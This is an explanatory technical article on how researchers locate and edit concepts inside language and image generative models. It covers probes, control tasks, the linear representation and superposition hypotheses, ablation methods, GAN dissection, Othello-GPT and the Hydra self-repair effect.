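# Locating and Editing Concepts Inside Image and Language Generative Models

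## What it means to locate and edit a concept in a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text or images, usually in response to a written request called a prompt. Instead of writing its rules by hand, developers use an automatic training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the output resembles the examples in a large collection of text or pictures. This produces a working program but no explanation of how it works. Researchers have repeatedly found internal activity in these models that tracks things a person can name, such as a country, a tree, a painter's style, or the mood of a sentence. A concept is anything of this sort that the model's output can express.

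Locating a concept means finding which parts of the model, or of its internal activity, the concept depends on. Editing means changing those parts so that the model produces the concept more, less or not at all, ideally without changing anything else. The motives are mostly practical. A developer may want to correct an outdated fact or stop an image generator from imitating a living artist, and retraining the whole model to fix one item would cost far too much.

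### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by predicting one token after another. Most current ones are transformers, a design that stacks many layers. The model first looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explain; it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far:

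h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are what the layer's two halves, attention and neurons, add to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, one more table converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The stream has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

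Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiplying matching entries and summing the results), converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to blend the values into the current token's stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the word "bank" in a text that has already mentioned water, mud and fish. Attention carries information from those words to the position of "bank", and the stream there comes to reflect a riverbank instead of a lender.

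The neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed curve, the simplest of which (ReLU) turns negative values into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation value, multiplies a fixed vector, and the product goes back into the stream. Real concepts rarely line up neatly with single neurons, but Beckmann and Queloz sketch an idealized case in which one neuron becomes active when "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" have both reached the stream, and its outgoing weights add "in San Francisco".

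### Inside an image generator

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is the oldest of the main designs. It trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. After training, developers keep the generator, which makes each picture in a single pass. Its hidden layers are arranged as grids whose cells correspond to regions of the picture, so each activation has a position in the image as well as a layer.

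Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and teaching a network to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. *Latent* diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added to the network. The queries come from the half-finished image, and the keys and values come from the text. At every step, each word of the prompt has a weight at each patch of the picture, so "dog" can have a large weight where the dog is taking shape and almost none in the sky. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), earlier studies of the model Stable Diffusion found that the first steps settle the composition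 and the middle steps settle the style.

Visual autoregressive models are newer than diffusion models and closer to language models, since they predict tokens that represent parts of an image. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate images from coarse to fine. The model predicts a whole low-resolution grid of tokens at once, then a finer grid conditioned on the prompt and the coarser grids, and so on through ten scales for a 512 by 512 pixel image. Early scales fix the layout and later ones fill in detail. A concept can therefore be located by layer, scale and position on the grid, just as it can be located by layer, patch and step in a diffusion model.

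### Activations and weights

All these designs use two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which include the lookup table, the vectors that define each neuron, and the matrices that produce queries and keys. They stay the same for every prompt. The model computes activations from the weights and one input, and they last only for that run. Changing activations is therefore a temporary intervention that has to be repeated on every run, while changing the weights is a permanent edit that is included in every copy of the edited model. The difference matters for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs a copy can leave out a temporary intervention.

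Jiang and colleagues tried both a temporary and a permanent method of removing nudity from the pictures of a model called Infinity-8B. They first ranked positions in the model by how strongly the words for the concept fed into them. The temporary method replaced the text input at the top 5% of positions with a neutral wording while the model ran. The permanent method retrained the model slightly, with updates confined to the routes feeding those positions. On 4,703 test prompts, the unmodified model gave 211 detections of nudity, the temporary swap 55 and the retrained model 75. The swap made ordinary pictures much worse, although the paper describes it as leaving the rest of the scene intact. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the original model scored 29.3, the retrained model 29.9 and the swap 52.4.

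Most research on model internals studies activations, because that is where concepts can be observed. But a model's weights determine how it computes those activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have done little to study how weights produce the structure seen in activations.

### Concepts as directions

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 0), and a researcher thinks the vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "tree". The length of v is 1, so the dot product measures how far h extends in that direction:

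h·v = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 2

Suppose the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents "tree" in a model. The dot product of an activation with v measures how strongly the activation represents "tree". For the activation (2, 1, 0), the dot product is 2. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4, 0) and raises the dot product to 5. Subtracting 2v from the original activation gives (0.8, −0.6, 0) and lowers the dot product to 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

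The right amount to subtract depends on the input. The activation (1, 3, 0) has a reading of 3, so subtracting 2v would leave a reading of 1. The general rule is to subtract (h·v)v from any activation h. If a single weight matrix W produces the activation, one can make the edit permanent by replacing W with (I − vvᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix. Every activation the new matrix produces then has a reading of zero along v. In a transformer, one would have to make the same change to every matrix that adds to the residual stream.

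An edit may also unintentionally change other concepts. Suppose (1, 0, 0) stands for "green", which has a reading of 2 in h. Adding the three units of tree raises that reading to 3.8, and removing tree lowers it to 0.8. The reading of a concept along (0, 0, 1) would not change. An edit's specificity is how far it leaves other things unchanged, and here it depends on the angle between directions.

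The arithmetic is trivial. Whether it describes real models is the subject of the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state in roughly this form:

h(x) ≈ c₁(x)v₁ + c₂(x)v₂ + … + c_d(x)v_d

Each c is the strength of one concept in an input x, and each v is that concept's direction. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", and researchers later reported similar arithmetic in GANs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reduce the idea to two properties: concepts combine by addition, and scaling a concept makes it stronger. By this description, a concept can occupy several dimensions and still be linear.

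*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. The survey also separates measuring a concept along a direction from changing it by adding a vector. The tree example used the same v for both, which is an extra assumption. The best-known theory connecting the two covers only the final layer of a language model. By the survey's classification, a substantial share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis base their methods on it without testing it.

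A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons or dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly. Some overlap is needed because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and there are far more nameable things than that. This can work if most concepts are absent from most inputs, because concepts with overlapping directions then seldom appear together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five quantities, standing in for concepts of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the quantities were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions,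 and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which one number, h = c₁ − c₂, stores two yes-or-no concepts. A positive value means the first is present, and a negative value means the second is. If both are present, they cancel, and h is the same as if neither were. When each concept turns up independently in 5% of inputs, this happens once in 400. But a linear reader, which predicts each concept from h with a straight-line formula, can explain at most half the variation in either concept, however rare they are. So a poor score from a linear reader does not show that a concept is missing.

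If superposition holds, a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemantic behavior. But polysemantic behavior does not prove superposition. If two concepts have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap. Researchers still disagree about how far superposition describes large trained models.

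### Four claims about a concept

When a paper announces that it has found a concept in a model, it may be making any of four claims.

One claim is that the concept can be *read* from the activations. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about a finished picture from a diffusion model's activations partway through denoising. At every step tested, it beat a vision-language model that looked at the half-finished image itself. This shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model *uses* it, which is the next claim. In the earlier example of h = (2, 1, 0), suppose the next layer depends only on the third number. The reading along v is still 2, but adding or subtracting any multiple of v has no effect on the output. Showing that the model uses the concept requires intervening on the activations and observing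 a change in the output.

Showing that a concept *sits in a particular place* takes still more evidence. Deleting the word "Batman" from a prompt usually removes Batman from the picture, but this doesn't show that the model stores its knowledge of Batman in the prompt. An intervention can succeed because it blocks a route to the concept, or fail because a second copy elsewhere takes over. To support a claim about location, researchers therefore need to compare different places, and they need a meaningful unit of location. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights around it to match wouldn't change the model's behavior, so "the 412th number in the stream" is not a meaningful location. Individual neurons are meaningful units because the activation function, a fixed curve, acts on each one separately.

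The last claim is that the concept can be *removed*. An edited model may stop producing a concept on the prompts its developers tried and still produce it on others. Even if the reading along v is exactly zero, other directions may still carry information about the concept. The leftover vector (0.8, −0.6, 0) could still reveal the tree if trees tend to come with particular values along those directions. Researchers therefore run recovery tests, in which they try to bring the concept back.

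| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It can be read | A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) predicts the concept on new inputs | Whether the model uses it |
| The model uses it | Switching off, swapping or adding activity changes the output as predicted | Whether other parts carry it too |
| It sits in a particular place | The same intervention does much more there than elsewhere | Whether that is the best place to edit |
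| It can be removed | The concept is gone from the output, other outputs hold up, and recovery tests fail; or a proof rules out a class of readers | Recovery methods nobody tried, or readers outside the proof |

Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels, running from a concept's statistical presence in the activations to an explanation that predicts behavior it was not fitted to. The scale does not cover removing a concept, and Shi and colleagues warn that meeting one level does not necessarily imply meeting the earlier ones.

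A claim about locating or editing a concept applies to a particular model, a particular place inside it, a definition of the concept and a set of test inputs. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation are not well defined until all four are stated. In their example, one group of researchers looked for a gender direction leading from "king" to "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question. Both groups could report a gender direction, but readers could infer little about one result from the other.

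## Reading concepts from activations

The tree example took the direction v as given. In practice researchers have to find it, and the usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns the direction from labeled examples. They run the model on many inputs, save the activations at one layer and position, and label each one according to whether the concept is present. For an activation h, the probe computes

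p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 on examples with the concept and close to 0 on the others, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If training gave w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1, 0) would score 2 − 1 = 1, and p would be about 0.73. With more than two labels, the probe learns one weight vector per label. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, so it can combine the numbers in h in more complicated ways.

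Researchers score the probe on inputs it did not see in training. Its accuracy means little without a trivial rule's score for comparison. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to label named entities, such as people and places, in the activations of a language model. The probe was right 93.5% of the time, but giving every word the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Another common baseline is a probe trained on activations from a copy of the model with random weights.

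A probe that beats both baselines still shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model computes its activations from the input, so much of what can be inferred from the input can also be inferred from the activations. A powerful enough probe may make that inference itself.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work the probe does. They studied ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers in use today, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. These labels follow no rule of grammar. A probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing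 its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe predicted real part-of-speech labels with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2% accuracy. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A nonlinear probe was about as accurate on the real labels (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

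Selectivity can also change which layer appears to encode a concept best. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), and the second layer barely beat an untrained network (96.3%). But the linear probe's selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes there rely on word identity instead of any representation of grammar.

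Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique, points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its control label never changes with context. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, so it imitates the real task poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels cannot be in the activations, because an activation that identifies a word already contains what is needed to look up that word's label. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on the control task and so looked unselective, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

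A control task is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outscored this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

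Even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that a wide enough network with random weights lets a linear probe read almost any smoothly varying quantity. In their simulation, about 100 random units were enough to recover two hidden numbers nearly perfectly. They also tested DINOv3, a network that analyzes pictures but does not generate them, on drawings of people and animals. A linear probe explained 88% of the variation in the figures' positions, and a tuned probe explained 66% in an untrained copy of the network.

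The trained and untrained networks differed much more when Kutluozen and colleagues instead predicted the activations from the positions. The positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained network's activations and 2% in the untrained one's. Training therefore increased how much of the variation the positions explained, but most of it remained unexplained. The researchers expect that steering a model along directions like these would work on familiar inputs and less well on unfamiliar ones, but they did not test this.

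A low score is also easy to misread, because a linear probe may poorly decode information that is present in the activations. *Gen4U* (2026) probed large video diffusion models, including Google's Veo3, and found that activations from the less noisy stages still contained information about the video's content, but decoding it took more complex probes.

### Depth and missing objects in image generators

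Stable Diffusion learned from flat pictures, and the version that Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied in *Beyond Surface Statistics* was trained without depth measurements. They asked whether it nevertheless represents the layout of a scene while generating a picture. They generated pictures in 15 denoising steps and kept 617 usable ones. In each finished picture, one existing vision model outlined the main object and another estimated how near each area was. The researchers then trained linear probes on 246 of the pictures to predict these outlines and depth estimates from the activations of the self-attention layers, where patches of the picture exchange information. They tested the probes on the other 371.

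They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. At the last step the probes averaged 0.85, while the best probe on a randomized copy of the model reached 0.30. The probes' average was already 0.84 by step 5. In one picture, a probe outlined the main object at step 2, when a person would see little but noise. In another, a probe could read the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while the depth-estimating model, looking at the half-finished picture itself, failed until step 11.

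Chen and colleagues tested whether the image generator uses this map by changing it. They shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent (many small corrections) until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They did this only during the first five steps, with the same prompt and starting noise, and let the model finish the picture. The main object moved, and its median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. A similar change to the depth map reduced the median error against the new target from 1.02 to 0.63. Changes made late in the process could not effectively move the object.

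A score of 0.69 means the move was often incomplete, and gradient descent may also have altered other things in the activations. But general damage to the activations is unlikely to move an object toward a randomly chosen spot, so the experiment is good evidence that the model uses something close to the information the probe reads.

Newer image generators such as FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace cross-attention with joint attention. Text tokens and image patches form one sequence, and information flows both ways between them. The activation at the word "book" can therefore carry information about whether a book is forming in the image. This is useful because these models often leave out things the prompt asks for. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo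 of a car and a book" and had two vision models check which objects appeared. They then trained a linear probe on each of FLUX's 1,368 attention heads to predict the result of that check.

The best head gave 91.0% accuracy, and 300 heads gave more than 80%. Heads in the early layers were close to chance, presumably because the words' activations did not yet contain much information about the picture. In the first denoising steps, the model's current estimate of the picture agreed with the final labels only 41% of the time because most objects had yet to appear, so Baek and colleagues trained on the middle steps.

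They then subtracted the average activation for present objects from the average for missing objects, and added the difference to the activations of the object's word in the 300 best heads. This pushed the activations toward "missing", but the share of correct pictures rose from 81% to 92% for two-object prompts and from 18% to 40% for six-object prompts. Their explanation is that the model responds to this signal by drawing the object. Pushing in the opposite direction lowered the original shares to 72% and 2%.

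Random directions also helped, raising the six-object score to 30%, more than half of the full gain. This makes the score weaker evidence that the specific direction matters. A test on 100 failed pictures is more convincing. The missing object appeared in 70 of them when Baek and colleagues applied the change to the word for that object, but in only 14 when they applied it to the words for objects already in the picture. The method sometimes produces too many copies of an object.

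### Othello and the choice of variable

Both image studies began with a sensible guess about what to look for. A language model trained on the board game Othello shows what can happen when the guess is slightly off. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "C5", with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because a version trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on C5 predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

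Li and colleagues then probed for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. To test whether the model used this representation of the board, they changed activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, against 2.68 without the change. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the model had an internal representation of the board and that this representation was nonlinear "in an essential way".

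Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent ("mine" or "yours") instead of by whether it was black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe's accuracy on the same model rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

A linear probe cannot work out a disc's color from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, because that requires multiplication. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Even if both numbers are perfectly readable, a linear probe can only add them, while a nonlinear probe can recover the color. "Mine" and "yours" are more useful labels for the model than black and white, because the rules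 are the same for both players.

The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added a single direction to the residual stream at each layer, without gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way produced an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one by adding the "empty" direction produced 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the same labels are linearly readable even in a single-layer Othello model.

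A better choice of variable resolved the apparent conflict between the 2022 Othello-GPT results and the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and they doubt that there is always one correct choice of variable. For example, if a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects, it could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. The square is the natural quantity for computing gravity. Probing is inherently vulnerable to researchers' preconceptions because it can only look for concepts that somebody has already proposed.

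Nanda and colleagues suspect that Othello-GPT has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which do not need the whole board. From about the middle of a game onward, the model often had the legal moves right before the layer where its full board became readable. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves in these late positions.

### When a readable concept goes unused

The researchers in these studies found a concept and then confirmed that the model used it. Elazar and colleagues asked how often a concept found in a model turns out to be used. In their main experiment, they removed one grammatical property at a time from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, projected out the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing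 the most common label. If BERT relies on the property, its word predictions should then get worse. Because removing any directions could make the predictions worse, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

Five years later, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the six properties with gentler removal methods. One of them, mean projection, removes one direction per label, based on the difference between that label's average activation and the average of the rest. The table gives percentages. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

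| Property | Probe accuracy, Elazar and colleagues | Words correct after their removal | Words correct after random removal | Words correct after mean projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | not tested |
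| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | not tested |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | not tested |

The original study found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property hurt performance (p = 0.871). In the clearest case, a probe read phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing them did not hurt performance.

Six properties are very few for a correlation, and the largest drops in the original study are hard to trust. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 directions, and removing as many at random did almost as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Mean projection removed at most 45 directions, and removing as many at random lowered performance by less than half a point, so the smaller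 drops it caused are much better evidence that BERT uses these properties. LEACE, which provably stops any linear probe from recovering the property, caused even smaller drops.

The main conclusion still holds under the better methods, at least for these three properties. The coarse part of speech was the easiest to read, and removing it by mean projection lowered BERT's performance the least, by about 7 points. Removing the finer version lowered it by 29 points, and removing grammatical relations by 15. The result for phrase boundaries is narrower than it first appears, because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. These figures also come from the last layer alone. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may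 process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, and they applied the method to other layers to investigate.

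## Switching off parts of a model

Elazar and colleagues performed a kind of ablation when they removed a probe's directions from BERT. Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. The component can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a set of directions. One such set is the J-space, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) links to the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. If an image generator draws trees when a component is on and stops drawing them when it is off, that component was necessary for drawing those trees.

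### What to put in the component's place

Later layers still take the component's output as an input, so researchers have to put some value there. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compare the main options. If z is the component's normal value on the current input, they are:

- zero ablation: replace z with 0
- mean ablation: replace z with its average over many inputs
- resample ablation: replace z with its value on another input, repeat this for several inputs, and average the effects

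They also describe noise ablation, which uses the value the component takes after researchers add random noise to the input.

Suppose a neuron's value is 11 in past-tense sentences and 9 in present-tense ones. Tense changes the value by 2, but zero ablation changes it by 9 or 11. In training, later layers only received values near 10 from this neuron, so if the model now produces nonsense, the cause may be the unfamiliar value rather than the loss of information about tense. For this reason, McGrath and colleagues warn that zero ablation usually puts a model in a state it never normally enters, unless its training included randomly skipping layers. Zero ablation is less of a problem when the normal value is already close to 0. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in the language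 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

Mean ablation would set the neuron to its average, 10, which removes the information about tense and keeps the constant part. But an average can be abnormal too. Suppose the neuron's value, z, is 20 for past tense and 0 for present tense, and a later neuron computes ReLU(z − 15). The later neuron's value is then 5 for past tense and 0 for present tense, which averages 2.5 over an equal mix of sentences. Mean ablation sets z to 10, a value that never occurs naturally, so the later neuron is always 0. Resample ablation sets z to its value on a randomly chosen sentence, either 20 or 0, so the later neuron still averages 2.5.

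McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a value the component has taken on another prompt. However, the model may never have produced that value together with the other activations in the run. Single replacements also give noisy results, so the researchers averaged over 15 prompts. The choice of prompts affects which information the ablation removes. If every replacement prompt asks about a sport, the ablation scrambles which sport the answer should be but may preserve the information that the answer is a sport.

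### Trees, windows and doors in a GAN

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known ablation study of an image generator. It used GANs that each generated one type of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. In a GAN, everything visible in the picture can in principle be read from any hidden layer, because later layers compute the picture from it. Bau and colleagues therefore asked, more narrowly, whether a small set of units controls each kind of object. A unit here is one grid of activations, in effect a single neuron repeated at every position in the picture. The layer they studied most has 512 units.

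They first labeled the units. A separate vision model marked which pixels of each generated picture showed a tree, a window, a sofa and so on. They enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the picture, kept the areas where the activation exceeded a threshold, and measured how well those areas matched each object. The measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the unit's area and the object) / (pixels in either one)

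If a unit's area covers 100 pixels, the trees cover 150, and the two overlap in 50, the intersection over union (IoU) is 50/200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues added up the pixel counts over many pictures and chose the threshold that made the unit's area most informative about the object. One unit in the dining-room GAN matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in color, shape and viewing angle. It was one of 31 units in its layer that matched tables or parts of tables.

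To check the automatic labels, they asked people to describe each unit of a living-room GAN from the pictures that activated it most. People mostly agreed on a description for 201 of the 512 units. The automatic method confidently labeled 154 of these, and most raters accepted the label for 149. Some disagreements arose because people saw only the top pictures. For example, people called one unit "sofa", but across 1,000 pictures it responded mostly to ceilings.

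A match like this is still only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues then switched units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to the typical value where the object appears. They defined the causal effect of a set of units on an object as

effect = average amount of the object with the units on − average amount with them off

Objects usually depended on more than one unit, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try. So they assigned each unit a number between 0 and 1 and adjusted these numbers by gradient descent to make the effect as large as possible, with a penalty that kept the set small. They then ranked the units by these numbers and, for most experiments, kept the top 20.

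In pictures of churches, switching off more of the top tree units removed more trees, while the buildings stayed. The same units worked for every picture. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. But switching off the 20 units for tables or the 20 for chairs only made those objects smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. In bedrooms, the windows sometimes shrank and sometimes were replaced by a similar object, such as a painting.

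Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the scene nearly always contains it, as with chairs in a conference room, but they did not test this. These objects may also have depended on many more than 20 units, in which case switching off a larger set might have removed them.

Switching units on had limits too. Bau and colleagues chose 20 units for doors and set them to the same fixed value at one position at a time in pictures of churches. This could produce a door on a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and the door's size, angle and style fitted the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. They traced the change through the later layers and found that it grew larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the units can cause a door only where the surrounding activity supports one. How the later layers suppress a misplaced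 door remained an open question.

### Facts that depend on many neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, more than the 20 that the GAN results might suggest. They switched neurons off, which removes whatever those neurons would have added to the residual stream, and checked whether the model still got the fact right.

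Testing neurons one at a time can miss every neuron that contributes to an answer if no single one is necessary. Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 6 points, and ten neurons each contribute 1 point to that lead. Switching off any one of them leaves a lead of 5, so the answer doesn't change. The model gets the fact wrong only after seven of them are off.

Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it, so they conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct increases the score of the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off would remove that increase in both cases, so a neuron with an understandable role is not necessarily a good place to edit a single fact.

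Other behaviors depend on a more manageable number of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They measured m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, and used mean ablation in two ways. First they kept a chosen set of neurons and ablated all the others. Then they ablated only the chosen set. They compared both results with the full model and with a version in which all the neurons were at their averages:

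faithfulness = (m with only the set kept − m with all ablated) / (m of full model − m with all ablated)

completeness = (m with only the set ablated − m with all ablated) / (m of full model − m with all ablated)

A perfect set of neurons scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. A set of about 200 came close to both. Completeness is needed because a set can be sufficient on its own while other neurons do the same job. Faithfulness would then be high, but completeness would be high too, because ablating the set would do little damage.

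### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers often change in ways that compensate for an ablation, whereas the ten-neuron example assumed that the remaining neurons behave exactly as before. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball".

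They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct* effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer, calculated by passing the layer's output straight through the table that converts the residual stream into scores. The *total* effect is how much that score falls when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

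To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Neurons in late layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation.

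In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer directly contributes 2 points, ablating it therefore lowers the score by only about 0.6:

observed drop = direct contribution − compensation = 2 − 1.4 = 0.6

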